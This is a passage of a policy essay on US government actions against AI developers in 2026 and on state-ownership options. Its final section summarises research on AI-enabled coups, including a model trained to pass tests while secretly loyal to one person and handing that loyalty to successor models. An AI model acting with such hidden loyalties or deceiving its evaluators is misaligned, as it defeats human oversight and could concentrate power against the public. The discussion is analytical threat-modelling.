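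The Pentagon can insist on unrestricted use, and Anthropic can refuse and lose the contract. Lin confirmed that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. The legal dispute was about the penalties beyond the lost contract. Anthropic expected those penalties to reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

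### Two statutes and two answers

The Pentagon had based its designations on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. It won in one and lost in the other:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court in California | Suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the first statute |
| April 8 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Left the designation under the second statute in force during the case |
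| August 27 | District court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one |

The March injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. In April the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and left them open. The judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war, and refused to suspend the designation. The Pentagon kept removing Claude, and by early October, before the courts had finished deciding whether the ban was lawful, it had said that it no longer used Anthropic's products.

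The first statute covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin ruled in August that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had given the company no notice or chance to respond.

Giving Anthropic a chance to respond would have exposed a factual mistake in Michael's assessment, which warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government dropped this claim in court and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model. But it conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings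 are opaque, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage". Otherwise, she reasoned, officials could designate any contractor that enforced a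 lawful restriction they disliked.

Both courts may have read the law correctly, because the statutes differ, but their accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the Pentagon was punishing public criticism. The majority in Washington concluded that it was reacting to a contract dispute, reasoning that it had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years. The timing fits both accounts, because Anthropic refused the terms and criticised them in the same week. Hegseth's public complaint about the company's "arrogance" fits Lin's account better.

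On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Unless it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Other federal agencies may still use Claude.

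The September ruling could also affect safety. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and under the majority's reasoning such training could be grounds for exclusion. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They may be overstating the danger, because the ruling concerns what the government buys. A developer can sell the military a less restricted version while keeping its safeguards for everyone else, as Anthropic was already doing to some extent.

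### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, other officials worked with the company. In April Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos, a new model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Two months later the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order of June 12. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. American export law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter covered foreign users everywhere. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's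 *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Officials were apparently worried about a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's limits on tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm knew of no earlier case of the United States using export controls this way. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order.

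Officials may have had better evidence than they shared. But a jailbreak alone is weak grounds for singling out one company, since every frontier model can probably be jailbroken. The important question is how much more damage an attacker could do with this jailbreak than with other available tools, and outsiders have no good way to judge that.

The department first authorized Anthropic to release the models to certain trusted partners, and on June 30 it lifted the controls altogether. In a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required". Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

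Anthropic would have struggled to challenge the order in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export decisions from the law under which companies usually sue federal agencies, though a company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

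### The June executive order and GPT-5.6

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Fable 5 letter. The order disclaimed mandatory licensing and made the 30-day government review of new models voluntary.

The Fable 5 letter relied on export law, not on the order, so there was no legal contradiction. A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, but he needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose new duties on private companies. A developer that declined the review would break no law. But after June 12 every developer had an example of what else the government could do to it, and would have to consider that before declining.

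On June 26, while Fable 5 was still under export controls, OpenAI announced that it would limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI may have feared the same treatment as Anthropic, shared the officials' concerns, or wanted their goodwill. CNBC's sources and the White House disagree about how far officials were dictating such decisions.

Much else is unclear, including which officials decided to make the request, what they had found in the model, and how long they delayed its wider release. Some customers had GPT-5.6 by mid-July. Because OpenAI acted on a request, officials needed no legal authority, and there was no order for a court to review.

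### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth's other threat in February relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fulfil them before other orders. The president can also direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities, and can pay to expand production. Another part of the Act lets the government demand information from industry. The Biden administration used that part in 2023 to make developers report on training runs above 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked its order in January 2025.

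It is doubtful that the Act would have let Hegseth remove Anthropic's two bans. Commerce Department regulations generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not provide. Anthropic could have argued that the bans were among its regular terms, and that Claude without them was a different product. The government could have replied that these exceptions cover matters such as price and payment, and that a supplier cannot use them to limit what the military does with its purchase. Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead, so no court had to decide the question.

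The power to allocate services might matter more in future. Officials could try to use it to direct computing power towards defence work, which would be a step towards soft nationalization.

### How the cases compare

None of the government's actions passes all four tests:

| | Published criteria | Stated reasons | Appeal | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designations | In two statutes, one of them very broad | Yes, but Anthropic saw the assessment only after it sued | Yes, in two courts | Disputed |
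| Fable 5 order | No known standard for jailbreaks | In outline only, according to Anthropic | Very limited | Doubtful |
| GPT-5.6 request | None known | Not public | No order to appeal against | Impossible to check |
| June review scheme | Officials wrote a framework but had not published it by September | Not public | None needed, since developers may decline | Impossible to check |

The Pentagon could argue that it treated Anthropic equally, because Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and companies that accept different terms are not in the same position. That difference would justify giving the contract to one of those companies, but it does much less to justify calling Anthropic a security risk.

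The designations do best on the tests, although they look the most vindictive of the four actions. Both statutes required a written finding and allowed a court to examine it, which is how the public learned that the risk assessment was based on a misunderstanding of the technology. The GPT-5.6 request was much milder but did worst, because an informal request leaves little for anyone to examine.

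This uncertainty also affects companies that officials have not yet acted against. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with worries about the Pentagon's action. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. In another brief, 38 people who work in AI warned that such punishments would discourage open debate among those who best understand how the technology could go wrong. If they are right, the government will learn less from these experts about AI's dangers.

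### The case for acting without rules

Defenders of discretion can argue first that it lets the government act quickly. An American agency usually needs months or years to make a rule, but Commerce got two models switched off within hours. If the Fable 5 jailbreak had given criminals a serious new weapon, even a week's delay could have been harmful. Discretion can also make mistakes easier to correct. Commerce withdrew its controls after 18 days, whereas an outdated statute can last for decades.

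The argument that the government had to act quickly is stronger for Fable 5 than for the Pentagon dispute. The appeals court in Washington accepted that the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly. But the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and kept negotiating a new contract after declaring Anthropic a risk, so it could have shown the company a four-page assessment and waited a week for an answer.

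The need to protect sensitive information is a better reason not to publish everything. A detailed public account of a jailbreak would show attackers how to use it, and publishing evidence from spies could reveal its source. But officials can usually explain their reasons privately to the company, which already knows how its model works, and to a judge who can read classified material. In the Pentagon case, the government filed its entire record on the court's public docket, so the need for secrecy cannot explain why Anthropic did not see it earlier.

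The hardest objection for supporters of rules to answer is that rules may not cover threats nobody foresaw. The Hugging Face breach, for example, probably fell outside California's definition of a reportable incident. An official with broad discretion could have acted on the early warnings whether or not a rule covered them.

A law can allow for surprises by defining the danger broadly and the procedure strictly. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risks are meant to do this. The Fable 5 restriction lasted 18 days, which would have fit within one 45-day provisional order. Anthropic might have lost the same 18 days under the Act, but it could have demanded a hearing in that time and made the government defend its evidence. And if the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic claimed, the Commerce Secretary should not have been able to issue the order at all.

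## State ownership of AI development

Export orders and informal requests leave AI companies privately owned. In 2026 Trump said the government might take shares in them, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of each, and the journalist Spencer Ackerman called on the state to seize them. Whether public ownership would make AI safer depends largely on which of the six decision rights, from training a model to taking the profits, the state would gain.

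### Five forms of public ownership

| Proposal | What the state gains | What stays in private hands |
|---|---|---|
| Passive equity stake | A share of the profits | The other five rights |
| Golden share | A veto over listed decisions, such as a release | The profits and every decision not on the list |
| Public developer beside private ones | All six rights over its own models | All six rights over private models |
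| Public-private partnership | A say over training, release, access and uses, as the contract provides | Daily operation and part of the profits |
| One state-run project | All six rights over frontier models | Smaller models and products |

A government with a small stake in a company would benefit from the company's success but could seldom change its plans. Anthropic's co-founders hold a majority of the votes, so the government could not outvote them even if it bought every other share.

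A golden share is a special share that lets its holder veto certain decisions, regardless of the share's value. It can give the holder real control without any right to profits. But the holder can only block decisions. An official with a veto over releases could block a model's release until the developer had finished its safety tests, but the veto would not cover a model that the developer used only internally.

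A golden share and a partnership are both forms of soft nationalization, because the companies stay private. A single state-run project amounts to hard nationalization. Creating a public developer is not nationalization, because existing companies keep everything they have.

### What the government got from Intel and U.S. Steel

The Trump administration has announced 43 deals involving shares in companies or rights to acquire them, worth about $30 billion in total, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. By far the largest chip deal came in August 2025, when the government took 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with money it had already committed to the company, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chip-making.

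The US government received no seat on Intel's board, as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. According to the news site SAN, the government may buy another 5% of Intel if the company gives up majority control of its factories, which discourages Intel from doing so. Otherwise, the deal mainly gave the government a financial gain. Its stake was worth as much as $61 billion before a fall in Intel's share price cut that to about $41 billion.

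U.S. Steel is nearly the opposite case. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025, the government received a golden share but no equity. The share paid the government nothing, but it lets the government veto plant closures and some other important decisions. About three months later, in September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after Commerce Secretary Lutnick warned that Trump would use the veto.

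The government can have power over a company without owning shares in it. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board papers from a shareholder lawsuit against Intel. A Commerce Department lawyer had told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also contained a warning that "rejection will have consequences". Intel was counting on government grants, so officials could dictate terms before they owned any shares.

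The US government had no stake in Nvidia when the chip maker's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, less than two weeks after removing him. The White House allegedly lobbied the board intensely to reinstate him, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). A federal rule from January 2026 already entitled the government to part of the proceeds from certain AI chips sold to China. The government therefore had a claim on some of Nvidia's income and apparently some influence over who ran the company.

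After Huang's return, Trump said he might take a stake in Nvidia too. He had not raised the idea with the company by December 1, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia did not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

### From a 5% offer to a call for seizure

Trump has been interested in taking stakes in the AI developers themselves since at least June. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House did not say how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with one. Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, while Bessent wanted to put shares into Trump Accounts, the government's new savings accounts for children. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading developers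 in an interview published on October 1, but said "I might" when asked about taking shares in them. Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in that company.

OpenAI was more willing to share ownership. In early July news outlets reported that it was in talks to give the government 5% of its shares, worth nearly $43 billion at the time. Sam Altman wanted every American AI developer to put 5% of its shares into a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. SAN reported that the talks were at an early stage, that no other developer had agreed to join, and that the plan would probably need an act of Congress. OpenAI and the government had not reached a deal by the time of Trump's October interview.

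OpenAI would keep all its authority over its models if it gave the US government a 5% stake. Chivers (2026) points out in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* that Altman's idea lacks the board seats Sanders wants, and that it could improve the company's relations with the administration and limit a public backlash. OpenAI may sincerely want to share its wealth, but the public would get money without any say in safety.

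Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* puts the tax threshold at $200 million in annual AI sales, which would cover many companies besides the frontier developers.

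Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would give the public voting shares and, Fortune (2026) reported, as many board seats as the other owners. Seven commissioners would cast the fund's votes. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). With half the votes, the commissioners could block a training run or a release, but they could not order a safety measure that the other owners opposed.

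Sanders's office also proposes a yearly payment of more than $1,000 to every American, which would take $350 billion a year, or 5% of the fund's estimated $7 trillion. If the companies did not pay that much in dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to make the payments, and the first sale would leave it with less than half of the votes.

Public directors might also learn less than Sanders hopes. OpenAI's board safety committee did not prevent the Hugging Face breach, so public directors would have to make sure that early warnings reached them.

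The bill had not received a committee hearing by July. David Sacks, who was no longer the White House's AI adviser, called the proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders bases his case partly on fairness, arguing that developers built their models on the work of millions of people without permission or payment. That is a reason to share the profits, but it does not show that seven commissioners would make good decisions about safety.

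Ackerman (2026) goes furthest, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men should not control in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Some readers took this as a call to bail out the industry, because France had paid large sums for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies.

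American law makes this very unlikely. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and courts usually measure that by market value, which for Anthropic alone would be more than $1 trillion. The president also needs legal authority to take a company. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. The Defense Production Act originally let the government requisition some property in return for payment, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. Sanders avoids the compensation rule by calling his measure a tax, though shareholders would certainly challenge that label in court.

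### When the regulator owns shares

A stake in AI companies gives the government a financial reason to help them grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion. If a safety agency ordered a delay that reduced that company's value by 5%, or $150 billion, the government would lose $3 billion on its stake, which is 300 times the annual budget of its centre for testing AI models. With a 50% stake, it would lose $75 billion. The loss would show in the share price, making it easier to notice than an accident the delay had prevented.

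The US government already has a financial interest in the banks and drug makers it regulates, because the federal corporate income tax takes 21% of their taxable profits. That is in effect a much larger claim than a 2% stake. But the tax applies to every company at the same rate, while shares in one AI developer would give officials a reason to favour it over its competitors when they review models or buy software. Intel's board papers list one such favour, help with finding customers, among the benefits of having a friend in the administration.

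Altman's fund would reduce the favouritism by holding the same percentage of each developer. But it would still gain from the whole industry's growth, which a strict safety rule might slow.

State bodies also have a mixed record of obeying the state's rules. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) found that publicly owned organisations broke American laws on clean air and safe drinking water more often than private ones, and were less likely to face penalties. A fine means less to managers who pay it with public money, and a public body can ask politicians for help. Pollution control differs greatly from AI safety, but the finding is evidence against assuming that a public owner will be more careful.

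A government can reduce the conflict of interest by holding non-voting shares, putting an independent manager in charge of them, and keeping that manager separate from the safety agency. The current portfolio has no such arrangement. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that there are "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer".

### A public developer and the Tennessee Valley Authority

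A government could build its own models instead of buying into private companies. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim uses the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) as a precedent. During the First World War, President Wilson ordered a dam and munitions plants at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River. In 1921, Henry Ford offered to take over the site, promising cheap fertilizer and a million jobs. Congress turned him down, and in 1933 it created the TVA, a federal corporation that built more dams to produce electricity, control floods and improve navigation.

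The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) brought power to a poor region where private utilities had connected few farms. President Roosevelt also wanted it to serve as a "yardstick" for judging private companies' prices. Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti (2014) compared the region with similar areas and found that it gained factory jobs for decades, even after the federal subsidies ended. They estimated that the direct benefits to national productivity exceeded the cost, although part of the region's growth came at the expense of other places.

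The TVA's reservoirs flooded the homes of thousands of families. Private utilities complained that it was unfair to judge their rates against the TVA's, because the TVA had cheap federal money and tax advantages. The sociologist Philip Selznick showed in 1949 that established farm organisations had gained great influence over its agricultural programme, so public ownership did not protect it from a form of capture. Public ownership did not guarantee independence from the president either. In 2025 Trump fired enough of the TVA's directors to leave the board without a quorum.

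AI would be a harder business for a public company than electricity. A dam lasts for generations and produces the same electricity as any other power station, whereas competitors can overtake a frontier model within months. Anthropic's purchases and leases for a single year come to roughly eight times the annual budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research. To keep up, a public developer would need Congress to approve spending on a similar scale every year.

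A smaller public developer is feasible. Swiss public universities released an open model called Apertus in September 2025, though it was far less capable than the leading commercial models. A public developer could publish what each safety precaution costs and how well it works, as a standard for comparing private developers. It could also train officials who could later judge private models. This work would help with the government's shortage of expertise and would not require a frontier model. A public developer that did reach the frontier would add another team to the AI race, which usually increases the danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of such races.

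### The case for a single project

Supporters of a single project want to end that race, at least within one country or alliance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would start such a project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that once officials understood the military importance of superintelligence, they would not leave its development to start-ups. He expected the companies to join more or less voluntarily, much as defence contractors work for the Pentagon, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. In the same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme for AI like the Manhattan Project.

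In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a joint AI project between the United States, its allies and companies. They would agree on a pilot, expand it if it worked, merge the remaining projects into it, and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that this could be more legitimate and less threatening than a project run by one state or by big technology companies.

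Belfield's argument is partly about cost. He expected frontier training to need data centres using as much electricity as a city of a million people by 2030, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which almost no company could afford. This argument is somewhat weaker now, since Anthropic's computing commitments suggest that at least a few companies can raise money on that scale without the state.

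Security is a better argument for state ownership, because a developer that spends heavily on safety gains little if a spy steals its weights and runs them without safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND research which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. RAND defines five levels of security, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A government can vet staff, guard buildings and use its intelligence agencies to detect an attack.

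But it can do all of that for companies that remain separate. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, the research group where MacAskill and Moorhouse work, considers it uncertain whether merging them would improve security. One project would have fewer places to defend, but rivals might try harder to break into it, because it would contain everything worth stealing.

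The effect on racing is also uncertain. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 gave a safety level of 0.4. If all the American teams merged and their nearest competitor were a Chinese team 0.3 behind, the safety level would rise to 0.6 with enmity unchanged. But the safety level would fall to 0.3 if the merger turned a commercial contest into a military one and raised enmity to 1. A single project would therefore be safer than several companies only if the larger lead outweighed the greater hostility.

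Another argument for public ownership is economic. A government that counted every citizen's losses would pay for precautions that a private developer refuses because most of the benefit goes to outsiders. Voters could also remove careless leaders, but they cannot remove a company's executives. Both points assume that officials look after the public's interests and that the public can find out what they are doing.

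### The case against a single project

If several companies develop AI, the others won't necessarily repeat one company's mistake. A single project could train all its systems with the same flawed method and check them with the same flawed tests. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving each line of safety research its own team, because nobody yet knows which will work. That would preserve some variety, but the teams would still have the same leaders and probably the same models.

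Secrecy would make errors harder to find. OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood Research could see after the Hugging Face breach, but a military project might not let outside investigators in at all. OpenAI's disclosure may also have prompted other developers to check their own records, which could not happen if there were only one developer. Courts might also refuse to hear cases that involved state secrets, and state laws such as California's SB 53 generally could not bind a federal project without Congress's consent.

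The project might also lose some of the best researchers. Many people at American AI companies are foreign citizens, and a secret project might shut them out, as the Fable 5 order did. Others would refuse military work or miss owning shares in their employer. The loss might be modest if the government planned for it, since an alliance could admit citizens of several countries and contractors could pay more than the civil service.

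Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would be a mistake, mainly because a single project would put too much power in too few hands. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralize, but warns that a careless centralized project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. A government could get many of the benefits of centralization through soft nationalization. For example, it could secure the companies' data centres and reserve a few dangerous uses of AI for itself, while letting the companies compete in everything else.

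### What happened with atomic energy

The US nuclear program is a precedent for state ownership of AI development. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the work of the Manhattan Project from the army to the five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The government owned all the material that could fuel a bomb and the plants that produced it. Universities and companies such as General Electric operated many of the sites under contract, so even this near-total state monopoly relied on private skills.

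The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept nuclear weapons out of private hands, and no American nuclear weapon has ever accidentally produced a nuclear explosion. Civilian commissioners and a special committee of Congress gave elected politicians more oversight than they had during World War II, when Truman did not learn the details of the bomb until he became president.

Government ownership of nuclear weapons development in the United States did not end the arms race. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union during the war despite the army's security. The Soviets tested their first bomb in 1949, and the American stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 31,000 in 1967. The Atomic Energy Commission also brought back some domestic competition by opening a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos.

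Public ownership also did not make the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) take into account all the harm it did to outsiders. The AEC tested bombs above ground in Nevada and assured people living downwind that the fallout was not dangerous. Some of them later developed cancer and sued. A judge ruled for several of them in 1984, but an appeals court reversed the decision because the law protects the government from lawsuits over many policy choices. Congress did not create a compensation scheme until 1990. A private developer can lose such a case, although it may not be able to pay all the damages.

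From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate private nuclear power. Critics argued that it neglected safety to help the industry grow, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and split the two tasks between separate agencies. The same conflict would arise if one agency both owned the leading AI developer and approved its models.

A state AI project would probably be harder to keep secure than the US Atomic Energy Commission's nuclear weapons programme, and would disrupt the rest of the economy more. Bombs need rare material from huge plants, and only governments buy them, so the state could monopolise them without disrupting the economy. But millions of people already use frontier models at work, and a thief can copy a model's weights onto a portable drive.

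### Safeguards for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards for a government project, based on interviews with experts. The last column is a guess about how willing a government would be to accept them, because no government has faced the choice.

| Safeguard | What it would require | Likely reception |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Prompt reports of dangerous abilities, and a protected way for staff to dissent | Good for reports, cooler for dissent |
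| Pause protocols | A halt at set danger levels, which technical staff as well as leaders could trigger in an emergency | Poor if a rival is close |
| Board oversight | Technical experts with legal power to reject new training runs | Poor |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe | Fairly good |
| Geopolitics division | Plans for events such as stolen weights, a military threat or an internal power grab | Good |
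| Verification project | Technology for checking that states keep to an agreement on AI | Fairly good |
| Automated research plan | Limits on AI systems that do research, with more supervision as the research speeds up | Poor if it slows the work |

Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power, adjusted for better methods, by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause, to give leaders time to think. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies use for urgent warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A staff member who disagreed with a decision could remain anonymous by having a representative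 argue the case.

A government might well accept these reporting rules, because they give its leaders more information. They would also help a private company. At OpenAI, an emergency channel to senior leaders might have led somebody to stop the tests before the Hugging Face breach. The government could therefore require this safeguard at private companies without taking ownership of them.

The board is much harder to accept, because it could overrule the president on a matter of national security. But the AEC's history suggests that a president could disregard a board that only advised, and that its members could suffer for their advice. In October 1949 the AEC's scientific advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. Three months later, Truman ordered work on the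 bomb to go ahead. In 1954 the AEC took away Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the bomb counted against him. The government did not annul that decision until 2022.

For this reason, Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to make the board's decisions binding. That would be a much stronger safeguard, but the president might still appoint loyal members, challenge the law in court or try to dismiss people who voted against him. Congress would have the most influence before the project began, when it could withhold funding until the safeguards were in place.

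### A private monopoly under public supervision

The government could also let one private company dominate AI development and regulate that company closely, as it did with AT&T for much of the twentieth century. In 1913 AT&T settled an antitrust dispute by agreeing to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines and to limit its purchases of competitors. Federal and state officials later supervised its prices and services. The government took over the telephone system in August 1918, near the end of the First World War, raised rates, and returned the system to its owners in July 1919.

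Under the regulated monopoly, more than nine in ten American homes had a telephone by 1980. Steady income from phone bills also paid for Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor in 1947 and could spend years on problems with no immediate commercial use. A frontier developer without close competitors might similarly have time for long-term safety research.

AT&T used its position to keep others out as well. It tried to ban the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private, and the federal regulator took its side until an appeals court overruled the ban in 1956. That year the government also made AT&T license its existing patents to other companies, mostly free of charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues (2020) found that this permanently increased innovation in other industries but had no effect in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut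 competitors out. The government broke up the company in 1984.

A monopoly that slows innovation might not slow dangerous AI research, though it may appeal to people who think AI is moving too fast. AT&T resisted products that threatened its income whether or not they were dangerous, including a harmless plastic cup that attached to a telephone. A protected AI company would likewise have good reason to keep competitors' products off the market, but no particular reason to slow its own most profitable and most dangerous research. Regulators would have to make it slow down, and they would have no other frontier developer to check its claims against.

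## Concentration of power in companies and in governments

If a frontier developer's AI systems do exactly what its leaders tell them, those leaders could still use the systems to seize power. A protected monopoly like AT&T would have an obedient machine workforce and no close rival, and so would a state project. Making AI obedient does nothing to prevent takeover by the people who control it, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats as a separate risk from takeover by a superintelligent AI itself.

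### The power to refuse

Rulers and owners have always needed many people to carry out their orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need soldiers, police and civil servants, some of whom might refuse. Other workers could make a coup less rewarding by staying at home.

In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and 190 legislators got inside and voted down the decree within hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon the following April, attributed this partly to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively. Company staff can also resist. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to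 analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse.

If AI does the work of officials, nobody can refuse orders unless developers build refusal into the AI. Someone could then take power deliberately, perhaps within days, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence gradually, without anyone planning it. Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, since most officials in most dictatorships have obeyed. But a plotter can't know beforehand who will refuse, and that uncertainty probably deters some plots.

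### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a few people, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. All three assume systems far more capable than today's.

One way to concentrate power is to make AI loyal to a single person. A leader replaces staff with AI systems configured to obey the leader personally, over the institution or the law. A head of government is well placed to do this, because the army already takes orders from the top and each step can look like modernisation. The leader would need to automate only part of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stood aside. A chief executive could replace a company's researchers and security staff in the same way, but would still control only the company.

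A company's chief executive could give an AI model hidden loyalties more easily than a head of government, who would need help from inside the company unless the state ran the project. A developer could train a model to behave normally in tests while secretly serving one person, and then sell it to the army. If AI systems did most of the research, each model could pass the loyalty on to its successor without more human accomplices.

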